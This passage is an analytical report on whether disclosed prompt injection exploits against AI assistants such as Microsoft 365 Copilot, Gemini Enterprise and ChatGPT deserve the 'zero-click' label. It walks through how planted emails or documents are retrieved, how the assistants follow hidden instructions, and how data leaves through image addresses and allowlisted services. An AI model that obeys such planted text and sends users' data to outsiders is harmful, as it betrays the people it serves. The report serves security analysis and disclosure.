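# Zero-click claims and user interaction in disclosed prompt injection exploits

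## What does "zero-click" mean for an attack on an AI assistant?

In computer security, a zero-click attack works without the victim clicking on, opening or approving anything. Security researchers now also use the label for attacks on AI assistants, including some that work only after the user asks the assistant a question. In EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an outsider emails an employee. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot may find the email while searching for an answer, and instructions in the email then cause it to leak company data. AgentFlayer, an attack on an agent that runs on Microsoft's Copilot Studio platform, doesn't require a user's question. The outsider emails an address that the agent monitors, which triggers the agent to email customer records back within seconds. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling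 Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) and *AgentFlayer* (Zenity Labs) both call their attacks zero-click. Microsoft has since fixed both flaws.

### How planted text reaches a model

EchoLeak and AgentFlayer are cases of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content (an email, document, web page or ticket) that an AI system later reads and may obey. The user is the victim, whereas in direct prompt injection the user is the attacker. Before a model answers, the software around it combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and any documents that seem useful into one long text, called the context. The attack works because models cannot reliably distinguish trusted people's instructions from strangers' data, as *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman et al., 2026) explains.

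Whether an instruction in a document counts as an attack depends partly on what the user asked for, so a filter that examines only the instruction can't always identify an attack. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, imagine a document with a line asking the reader to send the completed report to a certain address. The line is part of the content if the user wants a summary, but it is a legitimate command if the user has told the agent to carry out the document's instructions.

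The more serious exploits involve agents. An assistant that could only produce text might mislead its user, but it could not send anyone a customer list. "Agent" has no settled definition; the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, applies the term to a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks on a user's behalf. A tool call is the model's request that the surrounding software run one of those tools with particular inputs, for example to look up a certain customer or send a given text to a given address.

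AgentFlayer targeted an agent with ordinary functions. Zenity Labs built a simplified replica of a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made and Microsoft had showcased. The replica monitored an inbox, checked a file to see which representative handled which account, fetched the customer's history from a Salesforce database with one tool and forwarded the request with another. It needed all of these functions to do its job, but together they meet the conditions for data theft that Brodt and colleagues take from the programmer Simon Willison: untrusted input, access to sensitive data and a way to communicate with the outside.

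Microsoft 365 Copilot gets its material differently, through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG assistant searches a store of documents or mail for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the context before the model answers. Ravia explains that Copilot's store includes the user's mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history. Anyone who can email the user can put text into that store, but the text enters the context only when a search retrieves it.

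### The four stages of an exploit chain

An exploit chain can be split into four stages. In delivery, the attacker plants the malicious text. In exposure, the text enters the model's context. In compliance, the model acts on the injected instructions. In completion, the attack gets past any remaining click, approval or filter and the harmful effect occurs, such as data reaching the attacker. An attack can fail at any stage, and any stage may depend on an action by someone other than the attacker.

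Delivery rarely needs the victim's help, because strangers can send email, share documents and fill in public forms. An exception is a link that opens an assistant with a prompt already filled in, which Microsoft calls a "1-click attack vector". The victim's click delivers the text and exposes the model to it at the same time.

Exposure is where EchoLeak and AgentFlayer part ways. Most assistants read nothing until somebody asks them for something. But developers can also give an agent what Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* calls an event trigger, which starts the agent when some defined thing happens, with no input from a user. An agent run that begins this way, or on a schedule, is an unattended run. Researchers noticed the difference early. When Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in 2023, they separated passive methods, in which the text lies in a source that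 the model may retrieve, from active ones, in which the attacker sends it to an automated system such as an email summariser or a spam filter. (The summary of their categories comes from *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026).)

Whether a planted instruction is followed depends mostly on the model. Brodt and colleagues point out that an instruction can reach the context and still fail, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests, though an instruction to do something the model would do anyway may need no further trick. An attacker can also make the instruction depend on what the user does. Chang and colleagues give the example of an invoice with a planted instruction to forward it to the attacker only if the user asks the agent to pay it. Asking for a summary would expose the model to the instruction without triggering it, but a later request to pay in the same session would trigger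 it.

For the attack to succeed, the victim may have to click a link that carries the data out or approve the agent's tool call. Attackers try to remove these steps. Ravia's team first used a link that the user had to click, then replaced it with an image, which a browser fetches automatically.

Other ways of dividing up an attack tend to obscure the part that matters for the zero-click label. Brodt and colleagues use seven stages, borrowed from malware analysis. The first, initial access, runs from the attacker's first move until the text is in the context. This is reasonable for tracing what malware does after it gets in, but it combines delivery and exposure, so an email that no model read for a month falls in the same stage as one that started an agent on arrival. Chang and colleagues sort attacks along nine dimensions, including whether the injected text concerns the user's topic and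 whether it carries a condition. They take the user's task as given, and none of the nine dimensions records whether a person had to ask for anything.

### What the label meant on phones

The term "zero-click" was used for phone spyware well before anyone applied it to AI assistants. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, contrast zero-click exploits with one-click exploits. In 2016, customers of the spyware company NSO Group were sending their targets text messages with links, and the phone was hacked only if the target clicked. NSO later offered zero-click exploits, which needed no interaction from the target.

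The best-documented of these is FORCEDENTRY. Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues at the research group Citizen Lab found it while examining a Saudi activist's phone (*FORCEDENTRY*, 2021). The phone had received 31 files through Apple's iMessage with names ending in ".gif", but none was a GIF and four were PDFs. As Beer and Groß reconstruct it, Apple wanted GIFs in chats to loop endlessly, so iMessage processed any file with that ending after the message arrived and well before it appeared on the screen. The image software ignored the file's name, worked out its true format and opened the PDF, and a flaw in the PDF code let the attacker take control. The activist did not have to open the message, or even see it. Marczak and colleagues also recount that in 2019 NSO used a flaw in WhatsApp calling against more than 1,400 phones within two weeks.

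The exposure stage required only that the phone receive the message, because the phone opened whatever came in. The compliance stage had no real counterpart, because image software processes a file without evaluating whether to comply, whereas a model may read an injected instruction and not follow it. Brodt and colleagues similarly class the outcomes of older code-injection attacks on databases and operating systems as deterministic and those of prompt injection as non-deterministic.

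The bigger difference is whether the victim can avoid exposure. Beer and Groß wrote that, short of not using a device, there is no way to prevent a zero-click exploit. With an assistant that works only when asked, a malicious email does nothing if the recipient never uses the assistant. Avoiding the assistant is no practical defence for people who want to use it, but the attack still depends on the victim's behaviour in a way that FORCEDENTRY did not. An agent triggered by incoming email is much closer to iMessage because it processes messages as they arrive, so the old meaning of "zero-click" carries over well.

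There is also a case for calling EchoLeak zero-click. Zero-click exploits were frightening partly because people who never touched suspicious links were no safer than anyone else, and caution does not help against EchoLeak either. The employee asks an ordinary question and has no reason to suspect anything, and Ravia states that, as far as the team knew, no user behaviour could have prevented the exploit. On phones, attacks that needed no user action were also attacks that caution could not prevent, so one word could cover both. An attack on an assistant can need a user action and still be one that caution cannot prevent, so people who use the word may mean either.

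### What the victim has to do

Published exploits ask for quite different things of their victims. Six cases cover the range:

| What the victim does | Example | Stage where the act usually falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | An incoming email starts an agent | None |
| Any routine request | The attacker's text is in the assistant's long-term memory and enters every conversation | Exposure |
| A request on a related subject | A search returns a planted document because it matches the question | Exposure |
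| Pointing the agent at the attacker's content | The user asks for a summary of a page the attacker wrote | Exposure |
| A click or page visit | The user follows a link that opens the assistant with a prompt filled in | Delivery, exposure or completion |
| An approval | The user agrees to a tool call | Completion |

A routine request is an ordinary instruction to the assistant, given without knowing that attacker text is involved. The line between "any" request and one "on a related subject" follows a distinction that Brodt and colleagues draw about how planted text returns to the assistant. Text in an outside store, such as a mailbox, may or may not return, depending on whether it is relevant to a query, while text in the assistant's own long-term memory returns every time. (Getting the text into that memory required an earlier exposure, which may have needed its own user action.) A request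 to summarise today's mail counts as related, since it reaches the attacker's email only because it is about mail.

Some chains require more than one user action, such as asking for a summary and then approving what the agent does next. It makes sense to classify such a chain by its more demanding action. The table's order is only a rough guide to how difficult an attack is for the attacker, though. People often ask for summaries of unfamiliar web pages, while a planted document about an obscure subject might not be retrieved for years.

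Setup done before the attack does not count as an act by the victim. Somebody had to connect the mailbox to Copilot and set the Copilot Studio agent to run on any incoming email. Zenity Labs advises builders to name the exact addresses that can trigger an agent, which would have stopped a random outsider. These choices matter a great deal to whether an attack is possible, but people make them beforehand and for unrelated reasons. If they counted as victim acts, nothing would be zero-click, including FORCEDENTRY, because the activist had to have set up a phone. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the standard for rating the severity of vulnerabilities, has a similar rule that assessors should assume the system is in any specific configuration the attack needs.

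The line between setup and user interaction is less clear for approvals. If a user told an agent last month that it may always send email without asking, that permission is part of the setup, but if the user approves a particular email during the attack, that approval is a step in the attack chain. A single setting can therefore move the same exploit from the bottom row of the table to a higher one.

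### Strict and workflow zero-click

In this report, a strict zero-click exploit is one that needs no action from any human but the attacker between delivery and harm. "Zero-click" has the same meaning for phone exploits, and Zenity Labs used it this way when it described AgentFlayer as happening with "0 human interaction". Only the first row of the table meets this definition.

We call an exploit "workflow zero-click" if the victim does nothing outside normal work but may have to make a routine request. Adversa AI's *Top 10 zero-click attacks against AI agents*, published in August 2026, defines zero-click to mean that "the victim takes no action outside their normal workflow". Its examples are a user asking an assistant a routine question and an automated software build, so the definition covers both strict and workflow zero-click exploits.

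"Normal workflow" can be read broadly. Many developers approve tool calls all day, so one more approval is normal for them. If habit were the test, an exploit could become zero-click simply because people had stopped reading the approval prompts. It seems better to count only requests that users make for their own purposes as normal workflow, and to exclude clicks and approvals, however habitual.

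Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find their weaknesses, also uses the term more loosely. Its *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports zero-click chains with "no human interaction beyond the initial agent invocation". This test depends on when the person acts, while Adversa AI's depends on whether the act is normal. Starting the agent doesn't count as interaction, but anything the person does afterwards would. Both tests would call an attack triggered by a simple question to Copilot zero-click. They could disagree about an attack that waits for a second, ordinary request later in the conversation, like the one with the invoice.

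Leaving out one word can make a workflow zero-click exploit sound like a strict one. Ravia wrote that EchoLeak requires "no specific user interaction", which could still mean that the user has to ask Copilot something. A later paper, *EchoLeak* (2025), omits "specific" and describes the same attack as working "with no user interaction".

Both definitions are valid, but they are useful for different decisions. If an exploit is workflow zero-click, training staff to be more careful will not stop it. If it is strict zero-click, the attacker also does not have to wait for anyone to use the assistant, so light use may not keep an organisation's exposure low.

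The choice can affect how a vendor ranks a flaw. In its severity classification for AI systems, Microsoft rates a prompt injection that steals another user's data as Critical if it requires no user interaction (for example, "zero click") and as Important if it requires some (for example, "one or more clicks"). These examples don't settle how to rate an attack that requires the user to make a routine request, which is an interaction but involves no click.

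### Where a routine request fits in the standard score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) has a field called User Interaction, which records whether anyone other than the attacker must take part in the attack. The score is highest when no one else has to. *User Interaction*, a reference page from the vulnerability coordination centre CERT/CC, gives the definitions from both CVSS versions now in use.

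Version 3.1 has two values. None means that an attacker can exploit the system without interaction from any user, and Required means that a user must take some action before exploitation is possible. Read plainly, this makes a routine request Required, because there is no exploit until the employee asks Copilot something. An assessor could argue for None by saying that being asked questions is an assistant's normal state, as receiving messages is a phone's, and applying the rule about assuming the necessary configuration. This seems wrong, because asking a question is something a user does, not part of how the system is configured. The argument is also harder to sustain under version 4.0, where the test is whether a separate user "(or user-initiated process)" must participate. An assistant that runs a search because someone asked it to fits that description.

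Version 4.0 keeps None and splits Required in two:

- Passive means limited interaction by the targeted user with the vulnerable system and the attacker's payload. The interaction counts as involuntary, and the user does not actively subvert any protection. FIRST's examples include using a website that an attacker has modified, and running an application that calls a malicious program planted on the machine.
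- Active means "specific, conscious interactions" with the system and the payload, or actions that subvert protections. The examples include importing a file in a specific manner, and accepting or dismissing security warnings.

Two of the six victim acts are easy to classify. An email that starts an agent by arriving is None, and an approval is Active almost by definition. The routine request is harder to classify. The employee deliberately uses the vulnerable system, which suggests Active, but never knowingly touches the payload, which suggests Passive. If "interaction with the payload" means direct contact with it, neither value strictly applies.

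Security companies that explained the new version to their customers defined Passive slightly differently, and a routine request fits one definition more clearly than the other. According to Finite State's *All you need is exploit maturity*, Passive covers user activity that a savvy user could not have spotted and avoided, which fits a question to Copilot very well. Tenable's *CVSSv4 is coming* describes Passive interactions as typically involuntary and requiring no conscious decision, with a routine login as the example. Asking a question is a conscious decision, but so is logging in, which suggests that the contact with the attack is what has to be involuntary. On that reading, the routine request is Passive. This is probably the best answer, and FIRST's example of the application that calls a planted program supports it, because there too the user starts something ordinary and the software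 finds the attacker's material by itself.

Cases where the user points the agent at the attacker's document are even harder to classify. They resemble both visiting a modified website (Passive) and importing a file (Active), and the choice may depend on how specific the user's instruction has to be.

User Interaction also has no value for an ordinary act that may never happen, such as a request on the particular subject an attack depends on. FIRST has a separate field, Attack Requirements, for conditions under which an attack may succeed only occasionally. Its examples are a race between two processes and a position on the network path between two machines, and they don't include what people ask their assistants.

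## What must the victim do when the assistant searches by itself?

When a RAG assistant's own search retrieves planted text, the user has not mentioned that text and may not know it exists. The attacker therefore has to predict what the user will ask, or write text that will be retrieved for a wide range of questions.

EchoLeak is the best-documented attack of this kind. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that researchers at the startup Aim Security took about three months to reverse-engineer Microsoft 365 Copilot. Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Aim held back its report until the fix was complete in June. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers.

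### EchoLeak stage by stage

The attacker could deliver the injection in one email from any address, and the employee did not have to open it. Microsoft uses classifiers that are meant to stop injected instructions before they reach Copilot's model, but they missed this injection. Ravia, whose team found the flaw, argues that such classifiers are hard to train because good collections of real injections are scarce and an injection can be written on almost any topic, in almost any tone or language.

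Copilot's search returned the email later, along with legitimate material, when the employee asked a question. The case study *EchoLeak* lists the user's question as the second of five steps in the attack.

At the compliance stage, the model followed the email's instruction to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and write it into a web address on the attacker's server. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted outsider makes the model use trusted internal data without the user's consent. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, doubts that this pattern is new or needs its own name, because models have never been able to take account of where text came from.

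The attack could leak only what was in Copilot's context at the time: the conversation so far, the documents that Copilot had fetched, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. The employee's question therefore affected both whether the attack worked and how much it could leak. A question about parental leave might retrieve the attacker's email but little worth stealing. Long conversations were riskier. Ravia says that the attack also worked in conversations with several turns, so an employee who discussed a confidential deal and then asked about leave could leak the deal.

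At the completion stage, something had to visit the web address for the data to reach the attacker. To remove the need for user interaction, Aim's researchers worked mostly on this stage.

### How Aim removed the clicks

In the first version, Copilot's answer contained a link to the attacker's server, with the stolen data in the address. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but it missed links written in one particular way. The data left the company only if the employee clicked the link.

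The second version used an image instead of a link, because a browser loads images without a click. Copilot's web page had a policy that let the browser load images only from listed sites, and the attacker's server was not on the list. Several Microsoft services were, so the team looked for one that would forward the request to the attacker's server. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but this route worked only if the user had connected to SharePoint and accepted the attacker's invitation to view a site.

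The employee no longer had to click a link that Copilot had presented, but did have to accept a stranger's invitation to a site that, in Ravia's words, they had "never heard of". A careful employee might be more likely to refuse the invitation than the link. The team was still encouraged, because the chain now reached the attacker's server without the employee clicking on the answer.

The third version replaced SharePoint with a service from Microsoft Teams, the chat and meetings program, which needed no invitation. The browser now sent the data as soon as Copilot's answer appeared. The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to cite it as a source. According to the case study, the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image.

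All of these changes were to the completion stage. Exposure was the same in the third version as in the first, because the employee still had to ask Copilot something that retrieved the email. The case study's distinction between "one-click" and "zero-click" variants of EchoLeak is based only on what the user does after Copilot has answered. Willison's summary is more exact. He writes that once the email is in the mailbox, the "remaining trick" is to make an innocuous question likely to retrieve it.

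### What "no specific victim behavior" leaves out

Ravia claims that the attack works without "relying on any specific victim behavior", meaning that the victim need not ask Copilot a particular question. This is compatible with the case study's assumption that the victim "will at least occasionally invoke Copilot" during normal work. The case study calls the attack zero-click because the victim need do nothing "beyond Copilot processing the email", but Copilot processes the email only because the victim has asked it for something.

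The case study gives two examples of employee requests that could expose Copilot to the attacker's email. If an employee asked for a summary of recent emails, Copilot would retrieve the message whatever it was about, which makes this request easy to exploit, but only until newer mail pushes the message out of the summary. If the employee asked for information about a certain project, Copilot would retrieve the message only if it seemed to concern that project, though this could happen months later.

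Public descriptions of EchoLeak tended to omit the qualification. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Cybersecurity Dive that the attack worked "without requiring any user interaction whatsoever". Goldman writes that Copilot "scans the user's emails in the background" and so reads the attacker's message. If Copilot worked that way, EchoLeak would be strict zero-click, like AgentFlayer. But Ravia describes Copilot as retrieving content relevant to users' queries. The software may well index mail in advance to make it searchable, which could explain the confusion, but indexing an email doesn't put it in the model's context.

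United Nations University's *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot* makes as strong a claim as Gruss did, stating that attacks traditionally need some user interaction and that EchoLeak "obliterates this requirement entirely". TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* is more careful, saying "without (almost) any user interaction". RedGem's *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* is the oddest case, because the second step in its attack sequence is a user asking Copilot a business question, such as a request to analyse an earnings report.

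Aim was also inconsistent about whether an organisation could have protected itself. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim's public page on EchoLeak says that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external emails, which would have stopped exposure no matter what employees asked. The most likely explanation is timing. The case study mentions that Microsoft's patches "reportedly introduced" options of this kind. If they did, Ravia's statement could be true of Copilot before the fix, and the public page's statement could be true after it.

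### Spreading one email over many subjects

Aim had good reason to think that the user's exact question mattered little, because of how it had written the email. A RAG search typically converts each passage of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the user's question in the same way, then adds the passages closest to the question to the model's context. Ravia assumes for simplicity that Copilot's search works like this, but notes that it might not.

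An email about a single subject has one position in this space of meanings, and only questions close to that position will retrieve it. Ravia says that studying the target and guessing what people there are likely to ask gives "a relatively poor retrieval rate". The attacker can do better by occupying many positions at once, either with many emails or with one very long email, which the software will split into passages that each have their own position.

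Aim chose the long email. It looked like a staff handbook, with sections on topics such as onboarding new employees and taking leave, and every section carried the attacker's instructions. Copilot needed to retrieve only one of them. Employees at almost every company have questions about these topics, so the attacker wouldn't need to know much about the target. But they are all human resources topics, and many employees may use Copilot for weeks without asking about any of them.

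The team had also considered a more systematic method. It theorised that slightly distorting a passage would change its embedding but leave a language model able to understand it. In a test with one of OpenAI's embedding models, the cosine similarity between a passage and its distorted copy fell as low as 0.7. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings and equals 1 when they are the same. Ravia notes that two unrelated subjects, greeting-card messages and the philosophy of science, were more similar than that. An attacker could in principle use such copies to cover the whole embedding space evenly, but the team didn't know which embedding model Copilot used. It therefore couldn't work out where each copy would be in that space, and used the handbook instead.

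Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the handbook email when asked about "various topics", but doesn't say how many questions the team tried, how many failed, or what else was in the mailbox. The mailbox's other contents could make a big difference, because a real company probably has its own onboarding guide, which would compete with the attacker's version for a place in the context. In a nearly empty test mailbox, the attacker's email might be the best match for many different questions.

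The evidence shows that EchoLeak didn't depend on one particular question, but it is far from enough to show that any question would have triggered the attack. We don't know what fraction of ordinary Copilot questions would have worked.

### GeminiJack and the budget search

GeminiJack, which Noma Security found in 2025, has a very similar structure. It targeted Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for searching and working with a company's mail, calendars and documents. *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* (Paganini, 2025) reproduces Noma's four-step account of the attack. The attacker shares a document, calendar event or email containing hidden instructions. An employee runs a routine search, "such as 'Q4 Budget plans'". Gemini retrieves the attacker's document and follows the instructions in it. Its answer includes an image whose address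 contains the stolen data, and the browser sends the data out when it tries to load the image.

Noma did not hide the human act, since it headed the second step "Normal Employee Activity". SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* reports that Noma calls the exploit zero-click because it triggers automatically when the target completes a routine search, which is workflow zero-click almost by definition. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* says the attack "did not require any user interaction", and a few paragraphs later says it runs when someone asks Gemini about "a related topic". TechNadu's *New AI-Native Threat* combines both facts, saying there was no user interaction "beyond a normal search".

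The employee's question had to be about the planted document's subject but did not have to repeat its wording. Noma's example was a document about budgets, which Gemini would retrieve when an employee typed "show me our budgets". Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma had described its findings accurately. Neither SecurityWeek nor Paganini reports how often such searches retrieved the document, or mentions any that failed to.

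A document about budgets covers fewer questions than Aim's handbook, but GeminiJack had two advantages that may have made up for this. One was the number of people who could trigger it. Noma said that the document would be retrieved when "any employee" ran such a search, and somebody in a large company is probably asking about budgets on most days. (This presumably depends on how widely the attacker can share the document. Paganini's version has it shared with "someone in your organization", which might mean only one person.)

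The other advantage was that the employee's question did not limit what the attacker could take. The planted instructions told Gemini to run further searches across all the mail, calendars and documents it had permission to read, for example for files containing the word "confidential" or "salary". Paganini writes that a single injection could extract years of email. EchoLeak needed a question that would retrieve both the attacker's email and something valuable, whereas GeminiJack only needed the employee to set off the first search.

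### The 2024 demonstrations against Copilot

Aim and Goldman both called EchoLeak the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. Whether it was the first depends again on the word "specific", because researchers from the security company Zenity had shown attacks on the same product ten months earlier. In those attacks, the user asked an innocent question and Copilot found the attacker's text. Bargury (2024) presented them in *Living off Microsoft Copilot* at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Dark Reading's *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* reported at the time that the attacks could reach victims who did not open emails or click on links.

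Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* lists six demonstrations from the talk. Three are not relevant here because they begin after the attacker has taken over an employee's account. In the other three, an outsider plants text and an employee's request exposes Copilot to it. According to Bargury's slides, the attacker in these cases can fully control what Copilot does, given "a guessable user prompt".

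The methods came from a series of experiments. Zenity Labs' *RAG Poisoning* describes the first, in which a disgruntled employee misleads a colleague about who will be the next chief executive of Microsoft. Zenity Labs' *Indirect Prompt Injection* moves from false information to instructions. It starts with a deliberately easy case, where the user tells Copilot to summarise the attacker's file by name, and admits that no real victim would do that. The later tests leave the file for the search to find. Willison, in *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot*, describes the trigger for the demonstration of data theft. The range of requests is wide:

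| What the user asked | What the attacker wanted | How the request reached the planted text | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who the next chief executive of Microsoft is | A false name | The file began with this question | Zenity Labs |
| A summary of a named file | Ten emojis instead of a summary | The user named the file | Zenity Labs |
| What Copilot knows about katanas | Emojis instead of an answer | The file was written for this question | Zenity Labs |
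| The bank details of a named company | A false account number | The text began with this question | Bargury |
| How to open a certain Microsoft administration page | A link to the attacker's site | The text began with this question | Bargury |
| A summary of an email | Theft of sensitive data | The email was the thing to summarise | Willison |

In most of these cases, the attacker chose one question and built a document around it. *RAG Poisoning* argues that nothing resembles a question more closely than the question itself, so a document that opens with it is sure to come up in the search. A user who phrased the question differently might well retrieve the document too, since the search compares meanings, but the article reports no test of this, so it is unclear how far the user's wording could differ from the attacker's. Zenity Labs claims that its final method works for any question,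 meaning that the attacker can choose any question as the target, not that one document will work for everything a user might ask.

In one experiment, the researchers targeted a question about the bank details of a fictional company. Copilot at first ignored the planted instructions and gave the correct details from a genuine spreadsheet. The article doesn't show whether Copilot's search had returned the planted file, but the attack worked after the researchers rewrote the instructions. This suggests that the search had returned the file and Copilot hadn't followed its instructions. Microsoft's filters still sometimes blocked the attack until the researchers revised the text again. So an attacker who guesses the question correctly may still fail, especially when a genuine document contains the answer.

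Some of the demonstrations also needed the victim to act afterwards, for example by paying money to a false account number or following a phishing link. EchoLeak removed this requirement by having the browser send the data out. It also replaced the single guessed question with a long list of subjects. Both were advances on the 2024 work, and Aim's public page fairly contrasts EchoLeak with attacks where the user "explicitly refers a chatbot to a malicious resource". But that contrast doesn't apply to Bargury's questions about bank details or the administration page, where the user didn't refer Copilot to any resource.

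### Does an ordinary question give the victim a chance to be careful?

The companies that disclosed these attacks have a good reply to the objection that asking a question is a user action. Security advice about clicking works because the user is deciding about something the attacker sent, and can look at the sender, check the address and decline. An employee who asks for the budget makes no decision about the attacker's document and has nothing to inspect. As Noma put it, "There's nothing unusual about their search," and the employee would have asked the same question without the attack.

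This seems right about the moment when the employee asks the question, and the employee may not even have had a chance to see the planted text beforehand. In the 2024 experiment on Microsoft's next chief executive, Copilot searched the attacker's file as soon as the attacker shared it, without the victim accepting it or knowing it was there. Noma says that an attacker could also share a Google document without triggering a notification. Zenity Labs' follow-up article, also titled *Indirect Prompt Injection*, points out that email removes even the theoretical protection of having to accept a file from a stranger.

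The user has a little more room for caution before and after asking the question. EchoLeak's email, a long staff handbook from an unknown sender, sat in the inbox until a question retrieved it. An alert employee could have found it odd and reported it, and a security team could have removed it from every mailbox in the company. An attack that runs on arrival leaves no time for this. After the question, the user might notice where the answer came from. In the experiment about the chief executive, Copilot displayed its source, which listed the attacker as its author. But later attacks controlled or suppressed the citations, and few people look at them anyway, a point Bargury makes sarcastically on one slide.

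A bigger weakness in the argument is its assumption that the victim "would ask anyway". People who use an assistant for their mail will almost certainly ask it to summarise recent mail. It is plausible that someone would ask about budgets, if enough employees can trigger the attack. It is doubtful that the victim would ask about the administration page, because most employees will never need to open it. The bank details fall in between. Hardly anyone would ask for them except the person who pays that supplier, but that person might ask every month and is the one the attacker wants to reach.

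Gruss told Goldman that Aim had achieved "the equivalent of the 'zero click' for mobile phones". The comparison mostly holds in that being careful would give the employee little protection. It doesn't hold for timing, because Aim's attacker had to wait for the employee to ask Copilot a suitable question, which was more likely with frequent use but never guaranteed.

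## What if the attack needs a particular task, document or reply?

EchoLeak and GeminiJack worked when an assistant's search happened to return the attacker's text. Other published exploits need the user to do something more specific, such as asking an agent to go through the day's mail, giving it a file or thanking it for an answer. Their discoverers call most of these zero-click too, but the technical write-ups nearly always include a step where the victim acts, so we can check what the user had to do.

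### Requests that send the agent into the mailbox

ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, which OpenAI launched in February 2025, spends five to thirty minutes reading sources on a topic and then writes a report. Users can let it read their Gmail as well as the web. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how the security company's researchers used a single email to make this agent leak an employee's name and address from the user's mailbox.

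Radware calls the third of the attack's four steps "Wait for User to Prompt Agent to Get Started". In the proof of concept, the user asked for deep research "on my emails from today" and told the agent to check every source that might have information about "my new employee process". The first part covered the attacker's email, whatever its subject, only if it had arrived that day. The second part suited the email's disguise as a message about a staff restructuring. Radware presents this kind of request as normal use of Deep Research, but doesn't report which other requests it tried.

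The victim did not have to do anything after making the request. The agent used OpenAI's servers to open a web address containing the data, so the attacker did not need the user to click a link or the browser to load an image.

Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests of the final version, without saying how many tests it ran. In the earliest versions, the model recognised the planted request as malicious and refused. In later ones it cooperated, but its browsing tool often failed to reach the attacker's server, or reached it without the data. The malicious email reached the agent in every version, because the researchers put it in the mailbox and typed the user's request themselves. The 100% therefore measures how often the attack worked once a user had asked the agent to read the right mail, not how often users make such a request.

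Radware's descriptions of the victim's part vary. The technical report's opening summary claims that the leak happens "with no user action". CIO Influence's *Radware Uncovers First Zero-Click, Service-Side Vulnerability in ChatGPT* reprints the company's announcement, which says the attack works "without any clicks, prompts or visible signs of compromise". This is hard to reconcile with a step in which the attacker waits for a prompt, unless "prompts" means confirmation messages. Ynetnews' *Israeli firm uncovers ChatGPT vulnerability that leaks data without a click* says that no user interaction was needed "at any stage". Radware's clearest description is in a September 2025 summary, also titled *ShadowLeak*. It explains zero-click as meaning that the user need not click or open a malicious link, and adds that "ordinary assistant tasks trigger the exfiltration", which makes the attack workflow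 zero-click.

OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in early August 2025, about seven weeks after Radware reported it. Radware reported a successor, ZombieAgent, in late September. OpenAI fixed it in December, and Radware (2026) announced the attack in January. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the new attack began when the user asked ChatGPT for "any Gmail-related action". It did not depend on Deep Research.

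"Any" may be too strong. If a user asked ChatGPT to find last month's message from the bank, it might never read today's email from a stranger. Radware simply says that ChatGPT reads the inbox and finds the malicious email. Radware reports a 100% success rate for this attack too, again without listing the requests it tested.

Another version of ZombieAgent could spread by email. ChatGPT collected addresses from the victim's inbox, and the attacker's server automatically emailed the same instructions to them. Each new recipient still had to use ChatGPT with Gmail and make a suitable request, which limited how fast the attack could spread.

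### Giving ChatGPT the attacker's file

In one of the AgentFlayer attacks, the user asks specifically about the attacker's document, rather than making a general request such as asking about the day's mail. Zenity Labs hid instructions in a document, in text too small and pale to see, and assumed someone would upload it to ChatGPT and ask for a summary. ChatGPT then searched the victim's connected Google Drive for API keys, which are passwords that programs use, and put them in the address of an image. The first version failed at the last step because OpenAI checked image addresses before loading them, but the researchers later got past the check.

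Zenity Labs put "0click" in the title of its article, and elsewhere Zenity Labs explains the term as "no user interaction". In announcing the whole set of AgentFlayer attacks, Zenity (2025) claimed that they work "without requiring any user action". This is true of the Copilot Studio agent, which an incoming email starts. It is not true here, and the article on ChatGPT acknowledges that the user has to upload a file "from an untrusted source". The article's reason for the label seems to be that "no additional clicks" are necessary after the upload. (Uploading a file usually takes a few clicks as well.)

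Five months later, Radware gave the same act in the same product a different label. The second type of ZombieAgent attack begins when the victim shares a malicious file with ChatGPT, and Radware calls it "one-click". Radware counted sharing the file as a user interaction, whereas Zenity Labs counted only interactions after that point.

Radware's label seems better because the user makes a decision about something the attacker created. Someone who uploads a document can ask where it came from, unlike an employee who searches for the budget. Zenity Labs is right that people give ChatGPT other people's documents all the time, often to avoid reading them, and reading this one would not have revealed the hidden text. Checking the source might not help either if a malicious colleague had planted the instructions in a file the company already used, a case Zenity Labs also considers.

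The attack still meets the definition of workflow zero-click, since asking for a summary is normal work. But it is an exception to the rule that caution can't prevent workflow zero-click attacks. Telling staff not to give unsolicited files to ChatGPT would stop some of these attacks, but it would not stop EchoLeak.

### Work that arrives as a ticket

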